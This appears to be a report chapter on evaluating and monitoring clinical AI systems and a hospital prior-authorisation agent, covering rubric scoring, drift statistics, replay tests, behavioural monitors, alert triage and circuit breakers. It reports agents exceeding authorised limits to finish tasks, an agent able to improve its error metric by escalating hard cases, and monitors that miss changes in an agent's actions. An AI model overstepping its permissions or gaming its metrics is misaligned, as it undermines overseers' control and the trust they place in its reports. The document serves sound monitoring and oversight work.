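Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) combined expert judgement, automated scoring and user feedback to evaluate one system, Hyperscribe, in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. Hyperscribe, made by the EHR company Canvas Medical, listens to a visit and turns the conversation into structured chart entries, such as diagnoses and prescriptions.

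The team assembled 823 cases, 736 from real visits and 87 synthetic. Two clinicians worked on each case independently. Each compared three to five of Hyperscribe's notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good note in that case. A language model then scored notes against the rubric. The team accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score over three runs was higher than the worst note's highest. Twenty clinicians wrote the final 1,646 rubrics.

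The team used these rubrics to compare seven versions of Hyperscribe, with ten notes per case for each version. The median score rose from 84% to 95%. The first four versions, which changed the prompts and the structure of the software, all scored between 83% and 84%. The score jumped to about 95% in the fifth, when the team switched to newer models, and stayed there. Better models therefore probably account for most of the gain. The test was still useful because it showed that the earlier changes had barely affected the median and that a later version could use cheaper models for simple steps without a measurable loss.

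Some notes can also be bad even when the median score is 95%. In the last three versions, a quarter of the scores were still about 80% or lower.

Live users submitted 107 feedback entries between September and December 2025, some of which led to repairs. One clinician reported that Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced such errors to vague instructions for identifying speakers, rewrote the instructions, and changed the speech recognition provider. Such reports then became rare. Over the three months, error reports fell from 79% of feedback to 30%, and positive comments rose from 14% to 45%.

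Those percentages describe what people chose to write, not how often Hyperscribe was wrong. If clinicians who kept finding errors stopped reporting them, or stopped using the software, the share of error reports would fall even if the software hadn't improved. The users were also early adopters, who may be unusually willing to comment. Feedback is better for discovering kinds of error than for counting them. The issues under investigation in the study include one patient's data contaminating another's record for unclear reasons, and a hospital would want to know about even one such case.

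In the study's experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note met at least one error, usually output in the wrong format. Automatic retries recovered most of these, so 99.6% of attempts finished. This figure only measures completion, so it would include a prescription for the wrong drug if the format was correct.

The work took 919 hours of clinicians' time and about $25,000 of computing. The team estimated the clinicians' time at $100 an hour, which comes to about $92,000, nearly four times the cost of computing. Much of this is a one-off expense because the team can reuse the rubrics. Testing another version costs about $3,600.

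Language models could write rubrics for two cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. In a companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), the team compared how the rubrics ranked the same ten notes. In the first four versions, two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than either agreed with the model's. In the last three, the model's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' at least as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other. About two-thirds of this change came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other, because most notes had become good and there was less to separate them. The model's rubrics also improved somewhat, and they seem reasonable for routine tests between versions if clinicians keep writing some of their own.

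Canvas Medical's staff led the study and the company paid for it. They have published Hyperscribe's source code and describe a public release of the de-identified cases, which would let outsiders repeat the scoring. The acceptance test for rubrics also introduces a bias. Only about half of the clinicians' rubrics passed, and a rubric could fail because the scoring model misinterpreted a legitimate criterion. Clinicians said that treatment plans were especially hard to turn into criteria, so the final scores may be least informative about some of the most important decisions. The rubrics measure whether a note reflects the visit, not whether the treatment was right or the patient got better.

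### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Hyperscribe's users can notice a bad note because they see it. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers a proposal for AI to identify normal chest X-rays in the UK and report them without a radiologist seeing them. Radiologists would then have more time for the abnormal ones. The UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

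Radiology departments check quality partly through discrepancy audits, which look for cases where two readings of an image disagree. If only the AI reads an X-ray, there is no second reading to compare, and a missed tumour might be discovered only when the patient returns with symptoms. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal. They consider incident reports insufficient because staff report so few problems with medical devices.

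Sampling the X-rays that an AI calls normal works well as a check, because radiologists would still read every X-ray it called abnormal and would notice false alarms there. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 3,000 are abnormal. An AI that catches 99% of the abnormal ones and clears half of the normal ones, in line with published results, would call 3,530 X-rays normal, including 30 that were abnormal. If radiologists read 300 of the 3,530 at random and found no mistakes, they could conclude that the AI had misread fewer than about 1%. That could still be as many as 35 patients, so the hospital would have to decide whether 300 readings were enough, and compare the result with how often its radiologists miss abnormalities.

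The reading has to be a fair test. Radiologists should find these X-rays mixed into their ordinary work, without a label showing the AI's verdict. Nash and colleagues point out that seeing some normal images also helps radiologists, who may otherwise lose their sense of what normal looks like. The department and the AI's maker also have to agree on what "normal" means, since some studies count harmless age-related changes as normal and others don't. The radiologist also needs the referral letter, because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear.

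This was still a proposal in April 2026, when UK law required a human to sign off each report. The rules for health AI are under review. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, makes recommendations for a new framework, and the government is due to respond to them.

The prior authorisation agent has already removed a similar check, because a clerk no longer reads each form, and the random audit has to make up for that.

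### When operational data can support a claim

Hospitals collect large amounts of operational data, such as denials, corrections and completed submissions, but these data are often a poor measure of quality. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using self-driving cars as its example. California made companies report how often their test cars' automated driving disengaged. The reports were useful for following each company's testing, but they couldn't show whose cars were safest, because companies tested on different roads and reported events differently. National crash reports have the further problem that they don't include the distance driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are safer.

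Lin and colleagues recommend starting with the claim and then asking whether the data fit it. Suppose the billing director says that the agent prepares better requests than the clerks, because insurers deny 8% of its requests and 20% of theirs. The claim has several weaknesses:

- A denial is not the same as an error.
- The numbers need the right denominator, which is requests that insurers have decided. Including those still waiting would make the denial rate look lower, especially when volume is growing.
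- The agent escalates 40 difficult cases a day to the clerks. Their denial rate could be higher even if they were better at every type of request.
- Somebody has to record the denials in the same way for both. If the agent logs every reply automatically and clerks log only those that they appeal, the comparison is meaningless.

The same data can support more modest claims. If denials at one insurer rise from 8% to 14% while the mix of requests and how they are recorded stay the same, something has probably changed, though the data can't show whether the agent or the insurer is responsible.

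To compare the agent with clerks properly, the hospital could assign some routine requests to clerks at random and have auditors check both groups without knowing who prepared which. The difficulty of the cases in the two groups would differ only by chance. Distinguishing an error rate of 4% from one of 2% would take about 900 audits of each group, more than when the baseline is already known, because both rates are uncertain. At 20 audits a day from each group, this would take 45 days, and clerks would spend about five hours a day preparing their share of the requests.

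## Detecting drift

The hospital's comparison of the agent with the clerks holds only for the weeks it covered. If an insurer later rewrites its criteria or the vendor replaces the model, the agent's error rate can change without any program reporting a fault. To notice this, the hospital has to track measures that would change if something went wrong and compare them with a baseline.

### What can change

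*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three changes in the data behind a predictive model. In a covariate shift, different cases come in but the right answer for each case stays the same. In a label shift, the mix of right answers changes, as when flu becomes more common in winter but its symptoms stay the same. In concept drift, the right answer for the same case changes, as it did when the insurer in the MRI example cut the time allowed since physiotherapy from twelve months to six.

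An agent can also drift because somebody changes the software around it.

| What changes | Example | Where it shows first |
|---|---|---|
| The cases coming in | A new sports clinic orders more knee scans | The mix of procedures, insurers and ages, within days |
| The right answer for a case | An insurer shortens its physiotherapy window | A new version number on the criteria; otherwise denials, about a week later |
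| The model or prompt | The vendor installs a newer model | The version recorded in the trace, then replayed test cases |
| The connected tools | An insurer's website renames a field or starts to time out | Failed, incomplete or repeated tool calls |
| The agent's permissions | IT grants a broader scope during an upgrade | A daily comparison of granted scopes with the register |
| The agent's behaviour | The agent stops searching scanned letters | Steps per run, skipped checks, escalations |

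Several of these can happen at once, as the new criteria and the website's time-out did in the MRI example. The patients were the same as before, so a hospital that monitored only its incoming cases would not have detected either change.

Some checks need no statistics. Software can compare the model version, the prompt and the granted scopes with the register and report whether they match. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a framework for financial firms, recommends checking a hash of the prompt at every run of the riskiest agents and querying the vendor's system for the model version every hour. A hospital should set up these checks first because they take few resources and identify the cause of the drift.

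### Changes in the incoming cases

The population stability index measures how far a mix of cases has moved from its baseline. Staff divide the cases into categories and work out each category's share in the baseline (b) and now (a). Then

index = sum of (a − b) × ln(a ÷ b) over all categories.

Suppose three insurers accounted for 50%, 30% and 20% of the agent's requests in the baseline period and 35%, 30% and 35% last week.

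- Insurer A: (0.35 − 0.50) × ln(0.35 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 0.054
- Insurer B: 0
- Insurer C: (0.35 − 0.20) × ln(0.35 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 0.084

The index is about 0.14. No term can be negative, so a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 are a large change, so 0.14 falls in between.

The index needs plenty of cases. With three categories and a long baseline, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.1 if staff calculate it from a day's 20 audited requests, but less than 0.001 if they use the 2,800 requests submitted in a week. Staff can count requests without knowing whether they were right, so they have no reason to use the audit sample.

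A value of 0.14 shows that the mix changed, but not that the agent's decisions got worse. A change in the mix can also move other figures. If insurer A denies 6% of requests and the other two each deny 10%, this shift would raise the overall denial rate from 8.0% to 8.6% even if no insurer became stricter and the agent worked exactly as before. This is one reason to review denials separately for each insurer.

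A well-known example of a changing patient population comes from early 2020. Epic's sepsis model alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems around the time of their first COVID-19 cases. Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although inpatient numbers fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

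Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains some of the rise in the share of patients who triggered alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would only have raised the share to 14%, and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day. The other 410 alerts a day were extra work for staff.

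Xu and colleagues cite the 43% as an example of a model losing accuracy, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and more patients may have needed attention. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses said there were too many. That was a reasonable response to the workload, whether or not the alerts were correct.

The figures also show why it helps to track alerts as a share of patients. Between the week of the first case and the following week, the number of alerts fell slightly, from 921 to 911 a day, but the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 11%. Staff who watched only the number of alerts would have seen the change at least a week later.

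### Whether a shift does harm

The main argument for monitoring inputs is that the correct answers needed to check a model's predictions are scarce and arrive late. A hospital that predicts deaths may need many months to record enough of them to see that its model has got worse, but it receives new input data every day.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. They trained a model to predict, every 24 hours, whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To look for shifts, they ran records from two periods or places through a classifier and tested whether its outputs were distributed differently, which didn't require data on who had died. They then simulated live monitoring by moving a 14-day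 window through the records from March 2019 to August 2020.

The detector found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which detects heart damage. At another hospital, it found changes in the numbers of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for clots), and the model's predictions got worse for several groups of patients. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases, and by 0.26 for those with nervous system diseases after the change in BNP tests.

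The choice of window also affected whether a shift was detected. The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier records, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave, using 14-day windows.

Subasri and colleagues report that retraining their model whenever a shift appeared raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. That figure is probably wrong. The paper also gives AUROCs of between 0.75 and 0.87 for five large groups of diagnoses. If the retrained model scored 0.87, the unchanged one would have scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Even if the retrained model were perfect, the unchanged one would have scored only 0.56. The 0.44 may be a misprint or in a different unit. The finding that retraining helped is more credible (P = 0.007), though the size of the benefit is unclear.

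The usual objection to this kind of monitoring is that many shifts are harmless. *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*, a 2023 preprint of the same study by Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, reports a shift among patients aged 45 to 64 with no fall in AUROC. It calls any statistically significant shift "harmful", which assumes what the study set out to show.

With enough cases, trivial shifts become statistically significant. If the insurers' shares moved from 50/30/20 to 47/31/22 over a week's 2,800 requests, the change would be highly significant on a standard test, because chance would produce one at least that large only about three times in a thousand. Yet the stability index would be only 0.004, and there seems little reason to act on so small a change.

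Dolin and colleagues avoid much of this problem by testing first whether the data have changed, and then whether performance has fallen by more than a margin that the hospital chose in advance as clinically meaningful. Tests for concept drift and for a fall in performance require the correct answers, but a test for covariate shift does not, so it can help identify which cases are worth auditing.

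In the running example, insurer C's requests have risen from 80 to 140 a day. The hospital could use ten of its 20 daily audits on that insurer for two weeks, which gives 140 audits. These should find about three errors if the agent got 2% of the requests wrong, and about 14 if it got 10% wrong. Spreading all 280 audits across every insurer would cover only 98 of insurer C's requests, so the gain is useful but modest.

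Other methods also reduce the need for known correct answers. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that compares an AI for detecting brain bleeds with five independent models. When the models disagree, the radiologist knows to take more care with that scan. A hospital could similarly use a second model to read the dates in scanned letters and send any disagreements to an auditor. But this method can't detect a mistake that all the models make.

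There is a strong case for statistical testing where the alternative is an occasional manual check. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. However, their argument covers predictive models and excludes language models. A shift in an agent's inputs is a good reason to audit the agent, but usually a poor reason to stop it. The absence of a shift is weak evidence that the agent is still right, because an insurer can change its rules, and therefore the correct answers, while the patients stay the same.

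### A running score for errors

The monitoring plan's trigger is seven errors in one week's 140 audits, regardless of the previous week's results. Auditors could find five errors one week and six the next without reaching it, although 11 errors in 280 audits is about twice the expected number. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running score that includes evidence from earlier audits.

The hospital first chooses the error rate it considers normal, here 2%, and the rate it wants to catch, here 4%. Each audited request then changes the score according to how much more likely its result would be at 4% than at 2%:

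- wrong request: ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02) = +0.693
- correct request: ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) = −0.021

If the score would fall below zero, staff set it to zero so that earlier good results don't hide later bad ones. They investigate when the score reaches a threshold, such as 3.

At an error rate of 2%, the score falls by about 0.006 per audit on average and stays near zero. At 4%, it rises by 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.021, or about 0.008. At that pace, it would take about 380 audits to reach 3, which is very roughly 19 days at 20 audits a day. The exact average, starting from zero, is shorter, at about 14 days, because the score can't go below zero, which cancels early losses.

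A lower threshold finds a real change sooner but also causes more false alarms. The table assumes that the error rate doubles suddenly and that auditors make no mistakes.

| Rule | Average time to notice a rise to 4% | Average time between false alarms at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more errors in a week's 140 audits | 21 days | 10 months |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 3 | 14 days | 5 months |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 4 | 20 days | 15 months |

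With a threshold of 4, the CUSUM beats the weekly count in both columns, but it is only slightly faster. No formula can extract more information than twenty audits a day contain, so a hospital that needs to detect drift within three days will have to audit more requests.

### False alarms from repeated looks

Each additional test for drift increases the chance of a false alarm. If staff apply a test with a 5% false alarm rate to new data each week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Checking a growing set of audits every day and stopping at the first significant result also raises the false alarm rate above 5%, because that rate assumes a single check.

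A valid sequential test limits the total risk of a false alarm across all the looks. The hospital can turn the CUSUM into one by letting the score go below zero. The score then measures how strongly the whole record favours 4% over 2%, and a score of 3 means that the record is about 20 times as likely at a true rate of 4% as at 2%. If the true rate is 2%, the chance that the score will ever reach 3 is at most 1 in 20, even if staff check it after every audit for years.

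This guarantee makes the test slow to detect a late change. After six good months the score would be around −23, and if the error rate then doubled, the score would take more than five months to climb to 3. It makes sense to start the sequential test from zero after a known change, such as a new model, and to run the CUSUM the rest of the time.

Both tests depend on the agent's normal error rate being 2%. If it is really 2.5%, the CUSUM will raise false alarms considerably more often, so the hospital should estimate the rate from several hundred audits. Only randomly chosen audits should count towards the score.

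Running many tests also increases the number of false alarms. Separate tests for twenty insurers, each at the 5% level, would produce about one false alarm per round. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, even as new tests keep arriving.

### Replaying fixed cases

When the hospital knows a change is coming, it can test the new version with a replay before any patient depends on it. In a replay, the agent again works through a fixed set of past cases for which the auditors have agreed on the right answers.

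*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) sets out a procedure for organisations that use other companies' language models. The organisations define which failures are unacceptable, sort test cases by type of risk, and run each case several times. They store the results with the model and prompt versions, and compare the results for each risk category with that category's limit. If a result exceeds the limit, they may change the prompt or workflow, or use a fallback until the system passes again.

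For the prior authorisation agent, the replay could work like this:

1. Staff choose 200 past requests, including difficult ones, cases that once caused an error and cases the agent should escalate.
2. They save the chart, letters and criteria as they stood at the time, and set up a mock insurer's portal so that nothing leaves the hospital.
3. The old and new versions each process every case five times, and staff take the majority result.
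4. Staff compare the requests and also the steps, such as whether the agent opened the scanned letters.

Difficult cases matter because ordinary ones produce too few errors to compare versions reliably. On 200 ordinary requests, the old version would get about four wrong and a new version with twice the error rate about eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The cases whose result changes between versions are the most informative. Suppose the new version fails 12 cases that the old one got right and gets right 2 that the old one failed. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be for the better as for the worse, and the chance that 12 or more of the 14 would be for the worse is less than 1%. Staff should read those 12 cases before they allow the update.

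Repeated runs reveal failures that happen only sometimes. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" in a different sense, for an agent that exceeds its authorised limits during a single task. The researchers ran each case eight times and selected those in which the agent overstepped at least twice. If an agent oversteps in two of eight runs, a single run could miss the problem three times out of four. In a sample of 600 runs with violations, three language models acting as judges rated about 97% of the first violations as helping to complete the task. A hospital could therefore see its completion rate improve while its agent broke more rules.

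A vendor can also change a model without telling anyone. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for customer service agents that reruns its whole test suite against the live prompt every day. If a test that used to pass now fails, the system drafts a corrected prompt for a person to review. The daily tests should reveal a change within 24 hours, but only if one of them covers it.

Connected tools need their own tests. An agent may depend on a tool's web address, login method and field names, and software can check each of these directly. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) provides 107 real changes, collected from software registries and changelogs, for comparing such checks. It also includes edits that break nothing, such as rewritten comments. These matter because staff will soon ignore a monitor that raises alarms over harmless changes.

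The test set goes out of date. If staff saved the knee MRI case with the old criteria, an agent that accepted physiotherapy from eight months ago would still pass. Each case therefore needs an owner or an expiry date. When an agent gets better, as Hyperscribe did when its makers switched models, its baselines also have to change, because a limit set for the old version could hide a serious decline in the new one.

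### The agent's behaviour

Traces record how the agent handles every request, including the 380 a day that nobody audits. Useful measures include the number of steps, repeated tool calls, skipped checks, escalations and the first use of any tool.

Suppose the agent searched scanned letters in 60% of its runs during four weeks in which the audit found nothing unusual. Then one day it searches them in only 50% of 450 runs. Chance usually moves this figure by two or three percentage points, so a ten-point fall almost certainly has some other cause, and staff can see it within a day. They still have to find out whether it matters. The agent may be giving up too early, or doctors may have started to record physiotherapy in their notes, which would make the search unnecessary.

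The baseline should stay fixed until someone has a reason to change it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a score to estimate which patients are likely to be hospitalised or die within 90 days. The score's positive predictive value, the share of its high-risk predictions that proved right, fell by 4% between 2016 and 2021, according to a summary by one of the researchers in OncoDaily (2025). Comparing each month with the one before would probably have missed such a slow decline.

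Staff also have to choose the baseline carefully, because an agent that was already skipping checks when the baseline was recorded would look normal if it kept skipping them. Narayanan and Nagaraj ask for at least 500 sample runs for the riskiest agents, and for people to approve the reasoning in at least 10% of them. The choice of baseline also mattered in *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for coding agents, whose accuracy depended more on which reference texts it used than on how it measured similarity to them.

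In a study published in July 2026, Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their own monitor in a simulation of 17 agents at a bank. The monitor turns each agent's written reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares the average vector of the latest 100 runs with the baseline average. The monitor flagged all seven altered agents and none of the ten stable ones.

This result is weak evidence about real agents. The researchers generated the vectors artificially, without a language model, and made the altered agents very different from the baseline. The stable agents scored 0.6 to 0.9 times the alarm threshold and the altered ones 3.3 to 8.3 times, so there were no borderline cases. An agent that skipped one check in every twentieth run might barely move the average. An agent's written reasoning may also stay the same while its actions change because, as Narayanan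 and Nagaraj acknowledge, a model's stated reasons don't always reflect how it reached its answer.

The simulation is more useful as a warning about thresholds. A common way to set one is to split the 500 baseline runs in half and measure how much the halves differ by chance. But an average of 100 live runs is noisier than an average of 250, so a monitor with this threshold flagged about 90% of stable agents in the top risk tier instead of the intended 5%. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the baseline, to match the real comparison, fixed the problem. A hospital can easily make the same mistake with simpler measures if it sets limits from monthly data and then applies them to daily data.

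*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes failures in live systems that ordinary accuracy figures missed. In one, an agent confused a client's record with a near-duplicate, and every later step was consistent with the wrong identity. The error took several days to discover. In another, a profile service began to time out and returned old or default values in a valid format, which led to wrong approvals although the logs showed no failures. The saved criteria in the MRI example would cause the same kind of error. Pandey recommends counting incomplete responses separately from successes and failures.

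Pandey also found that the same access request could get different decisions depending on whether it came through a web page or directly from another program, even though each route looked acceptable by itself. A hospital could check for this inconsistency by replaying the same request with the physiotherapy letter once as a fax and once as typed text.

The paper's experiments use artificial data, so they illustrate these failures but don't show how common they are. In one, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% for five simulated weeks while the system's outputs narrowed from 20 categories to three. A count of the categories revealed the change in week three. Entropy, which measures how evenly the outputs are spread, did less well, although Pandey presents it as an early warning. It fell in week three but returned to a healthy level in week four because the outputs were spread evenly across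 the only eight categories still in use.

Evidence from live systems is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini et al., 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from vendors and other sources outside academic journals. A hospital that buys a drift detector should therefore test it on a past change it already understands, such as an insurer's new form.

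### When the agent changes its own evidence

An AI system that affects what happens next also affects the data people use to judge it. Suppose a sepsis alert is right, a nurse gives antibiotics early and the patient recovers. In the records, this can look like a false alarm, and a model retrained on those records may learn not to flag similar patients. Subasri and colleagues list such feedback loops among the risks of retraining. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites work by Adam and colleagues on how these loops can make medical models worse.

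The prior authorisation agent can lower its error rate just by escalating more requests. If 40 of its 400 daily requests are difficult, and it gets 11% of those and 1% of the other 360 wrong, its overall error rate is 2%. If it starts to escalate the difficult 40, the rate falls to 1%, even though it hasn't improved at any type of request. The change may well be welcome, but clerks now have twice as many escalations to handle.

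The agent can also mistake its own errors for evidence. If it wrongly writes "physiotherapy completed" in a status note, it may read that note in a later run and treat it as confirmation that the physiotherapy took place. The hospital can reduce this risk by labelling everything the agent writes and not accepting those entries as evidence for a request.

Cases that the agent has never influenced give a cleaner comparison. A replay set from before the agent started contains none of its notes, though it slowly goes out of date. For current cases, the hospital can have software send a small random share to clerks instead of the agent. At 2% of routine requests, clerks would handle eight a day, or about two hours of work at 15 minutes each.

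After three months, the clerks would have handled about 730 requests, enough to estimate their denial rate to within about two percentage points. Comparing that rate with the agent's helps identify why denials have risen. If denials rise in both groups, the insurers have probably become stricter. If they rise only in the agent's group, the agent is the likelier cause. For an insurer with a fifth of the requests, the margin is more than four points, so the comparison will reveal only large changes there.

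Random assignment has to happen before the agent sees the request. The agent's group must also include every request assigned to it, even those it later escalates or leaves unfinished. Otherwise, the agent could look better in the comparison by passing difficult cases to the clerks.

Randomly assigning some routine paperwork to clerks instead of an AI system raises few ethical problems, because clerks normally did this work until recently. It would be much harder to justify withholding a sepsis alert from random patients if doctors believed that the alert saved lives.

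Random handling can't remove every effect of the agent, because the clerks read the same charts, including the agent's entries. To measure that effect, the hospital could replay some recent requests in a test copy of the EHR with those entries hidden and count how many come out differently.

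## Ranking alerts, stopping an agent and undoing its work

In the running example, the automated judge flags about 27 requests a day and staff audit another 20. Reading them takes nearly eight hours at ten minutes each, and staff also have to review drift alarms, denials and failed tool calls. A hospital that adds detectors without ranking their alerts will soon have more alerts than its staff can read.

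### When every alert looks the same

Suppose reviewers have time for only 15 of the 27 flags and read them in random order. A flag showing that the agent attached another patient's letter then has a 44% chance of going unread that day.

Hospitals have had this problem with drug alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system. It also cites evidence that clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per patient rose. At one large academic medical centre, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of these clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts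 by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept them.

Nurses have similar trouble with devices that track vital signs. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of such alerts, and staff sometimes ignored alarms or switched them off. AI can make this worse. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2025), which collects safety reports from the state's hospitals, describes a new AI program that sent so many notifications that staff reportedly took longer to identify an urgent finding.

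There is less evidence that ranking solves the problem. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that tiered alerts have proved feasible, but only in single-site studies. Still, a hospital that can't read every alert needs a better way to choose which to read first than the order they arrive in.

### Scoring failures before they happen

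Engineers often rank possible failures using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the usual steps, which for the prior authorisation agent would be:

1. List what the agent has to do, such as attaching evidence.
2. List the ways each function could fail, such as attaching the wrong letter.
3. Identify the possible causes, such as two patients with the same name.
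4. Work out the effects on the request and then on the patient.
5. Score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores.
6. Decide what to change.

*Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* scores each factor from 1 to 10, so the product, or risk priority number, can range from 1 to 1,000. Here are some invented scores for the agent:

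| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong procedure, and the insurer approves it | 7 | 3 | 9 | 189 |
| Leaves out the date of physiotherapy | 4 | 6 | 4 | 96 |
| Attaches another patient's letter | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |

The wrong procedure ranks first because no denial would reveal it, which is a good reason to audit some approved requests. The wrong patient's letter is the most severe failure, but it ranks last because it is rare and software checks every attachment. Those are reasons to spend less on further checks, but they don't make an actual case less urgent.

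The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) adapted the method for health care. Its version replaces the product with a hazard score from a table and uses a decision tree to account for how easily staff could detect the failure, according to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)*.

A simple severity scale is more useful for alerts about failures that have already happened. Hospitals that use the Betsy Lehman Center's *Safety assessment code matrix*, which also originated at the VA, already classify safety events as catastrophic, major, moderate or minor. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts a similar scale from a US military safety standard and attaches a response to each level. The examples in the table are for the prior authorisation agent.

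| Level | Effect of the failure | Required response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Undermines the whole process | Stop the agent and escalate at once | The agent is mixing up patients' charts |
| Critical | Produces a materially wrong result or misses something significant | A person reviews it before anyone relies on it | An urgent request names the wrong procedure |
| Marginal | Produces a degraded but usable result | Staff review a sample periodically | A request omits a helpful but optional letter |
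| Negligible | Has little effect | Software handles it, or staff defer it | An insurer's website is slow |

### A test with 10,453 findings

Boston and colleagues tested their method on an AI system that audits company accounts. They created a set of ten documents for each of 120 fictional manufacturers, including invoices, purchase orders, shipping records and bank statements. They ran the system on all 120 clean sets and on faulty versions of 100 of them, each with one planted error such as a wrong total or a mismatched quantity, for a total of 220 runs.

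The researchers chose an immature system with two known defects. The step that identified the document type didn't pass the result on, so the system read every document as an invoice. The step that was supposed to compare documents received nothing to compare. As a result, the system itself reported no problems in any bundle.

Some of the monitors examined the documents within a single run, some compared each run with the others, and a structural monitor checked whether the system had processed all the expected documents.

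| Scope | Marginal findings | Critical findings |
|---|---|---|
| Within a run | 10,136 | 0 |
| Across runs | 74 | 23 |
| Structural | 0 | 220 |
| Total | 10,210 | 243 |

Software tracked the marginal findings and people reviewed only the critical ones, which reduced the number to review by a factor of 43. However, the researchers had given each monitor a suggested severity in advance, and all of its findings ended up at that level. The test shows that fixed rules can sort findings quickly, but not that the severity levels were right.

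Some of the rankings look wrong. All 220 structural findings came from a fault in the simulator, which counted hidden Mac files as documents and so expected 20 documents per bundle instead of 10. One monitor produced 10,057 of the marginal findings. It had detected that the system read every document as an invoice, a defect serious enough to cripple the system. The routing rules did not require anyone to review these findings.

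The researchers recognised the defect because the monitor produced about 46 findings in every run. A hospital should group identical findings into one alert and have a person investigate anything that appears in nearly every run, whatever its severity.

Boston and colleagues found that the monitors behaved the same whether or not a bundle contained a planted error, though they had expected a difference. The two defects explain this result, because a system that looks for invoice fields on a shipping record will fail to find them whether or not the record's quantity is wrong, and a step with no documents to compare can't detect a mismatch.

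The same could happen to the prior authorisation agent. If its connection to the scanned letters failed, every knee MRI request that needed a letter would lack proof of physiotherapy, and monitors would raise the same alert for all of them. Staff would have to repair the connection before alerts could help them find the few requests that also had a wrong diagnosis. A connection that failed only for long letters would hide fewer errors, because the monitors would still work on the other requests.

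The null result is fairly credible because it contradicted the researchers' hypothesis. But they tested one early-stage system on one audit procedure and used no production data. They also didn't repair the defects and rerun the test, so their view that monitors could detect ordinary errors after repairs is still a prediction. Four of the five researchers work for Reins AI, a monitoring company that stands to gain from their advice to start monitoring early. A hospital can check its own monitoring by planting errors in a test copy of its system before launch. If the alerts look the same with and without the errors, the monitoring isn't ready.

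### A circuit breaker for denials

For the most serious failures, waiting for a person to read an alert takes too long. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses an agent when a measure crosses a limit. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* compares it to an aircraft's autopilot, which disengages when the plane leaves its safe operating range. The chapter suggests pausing a prior authorisation agent if an insurer's approval rate departs significantly from its usual level. It says the clinical and informatics teams, rather than the vendor, should set the limits.

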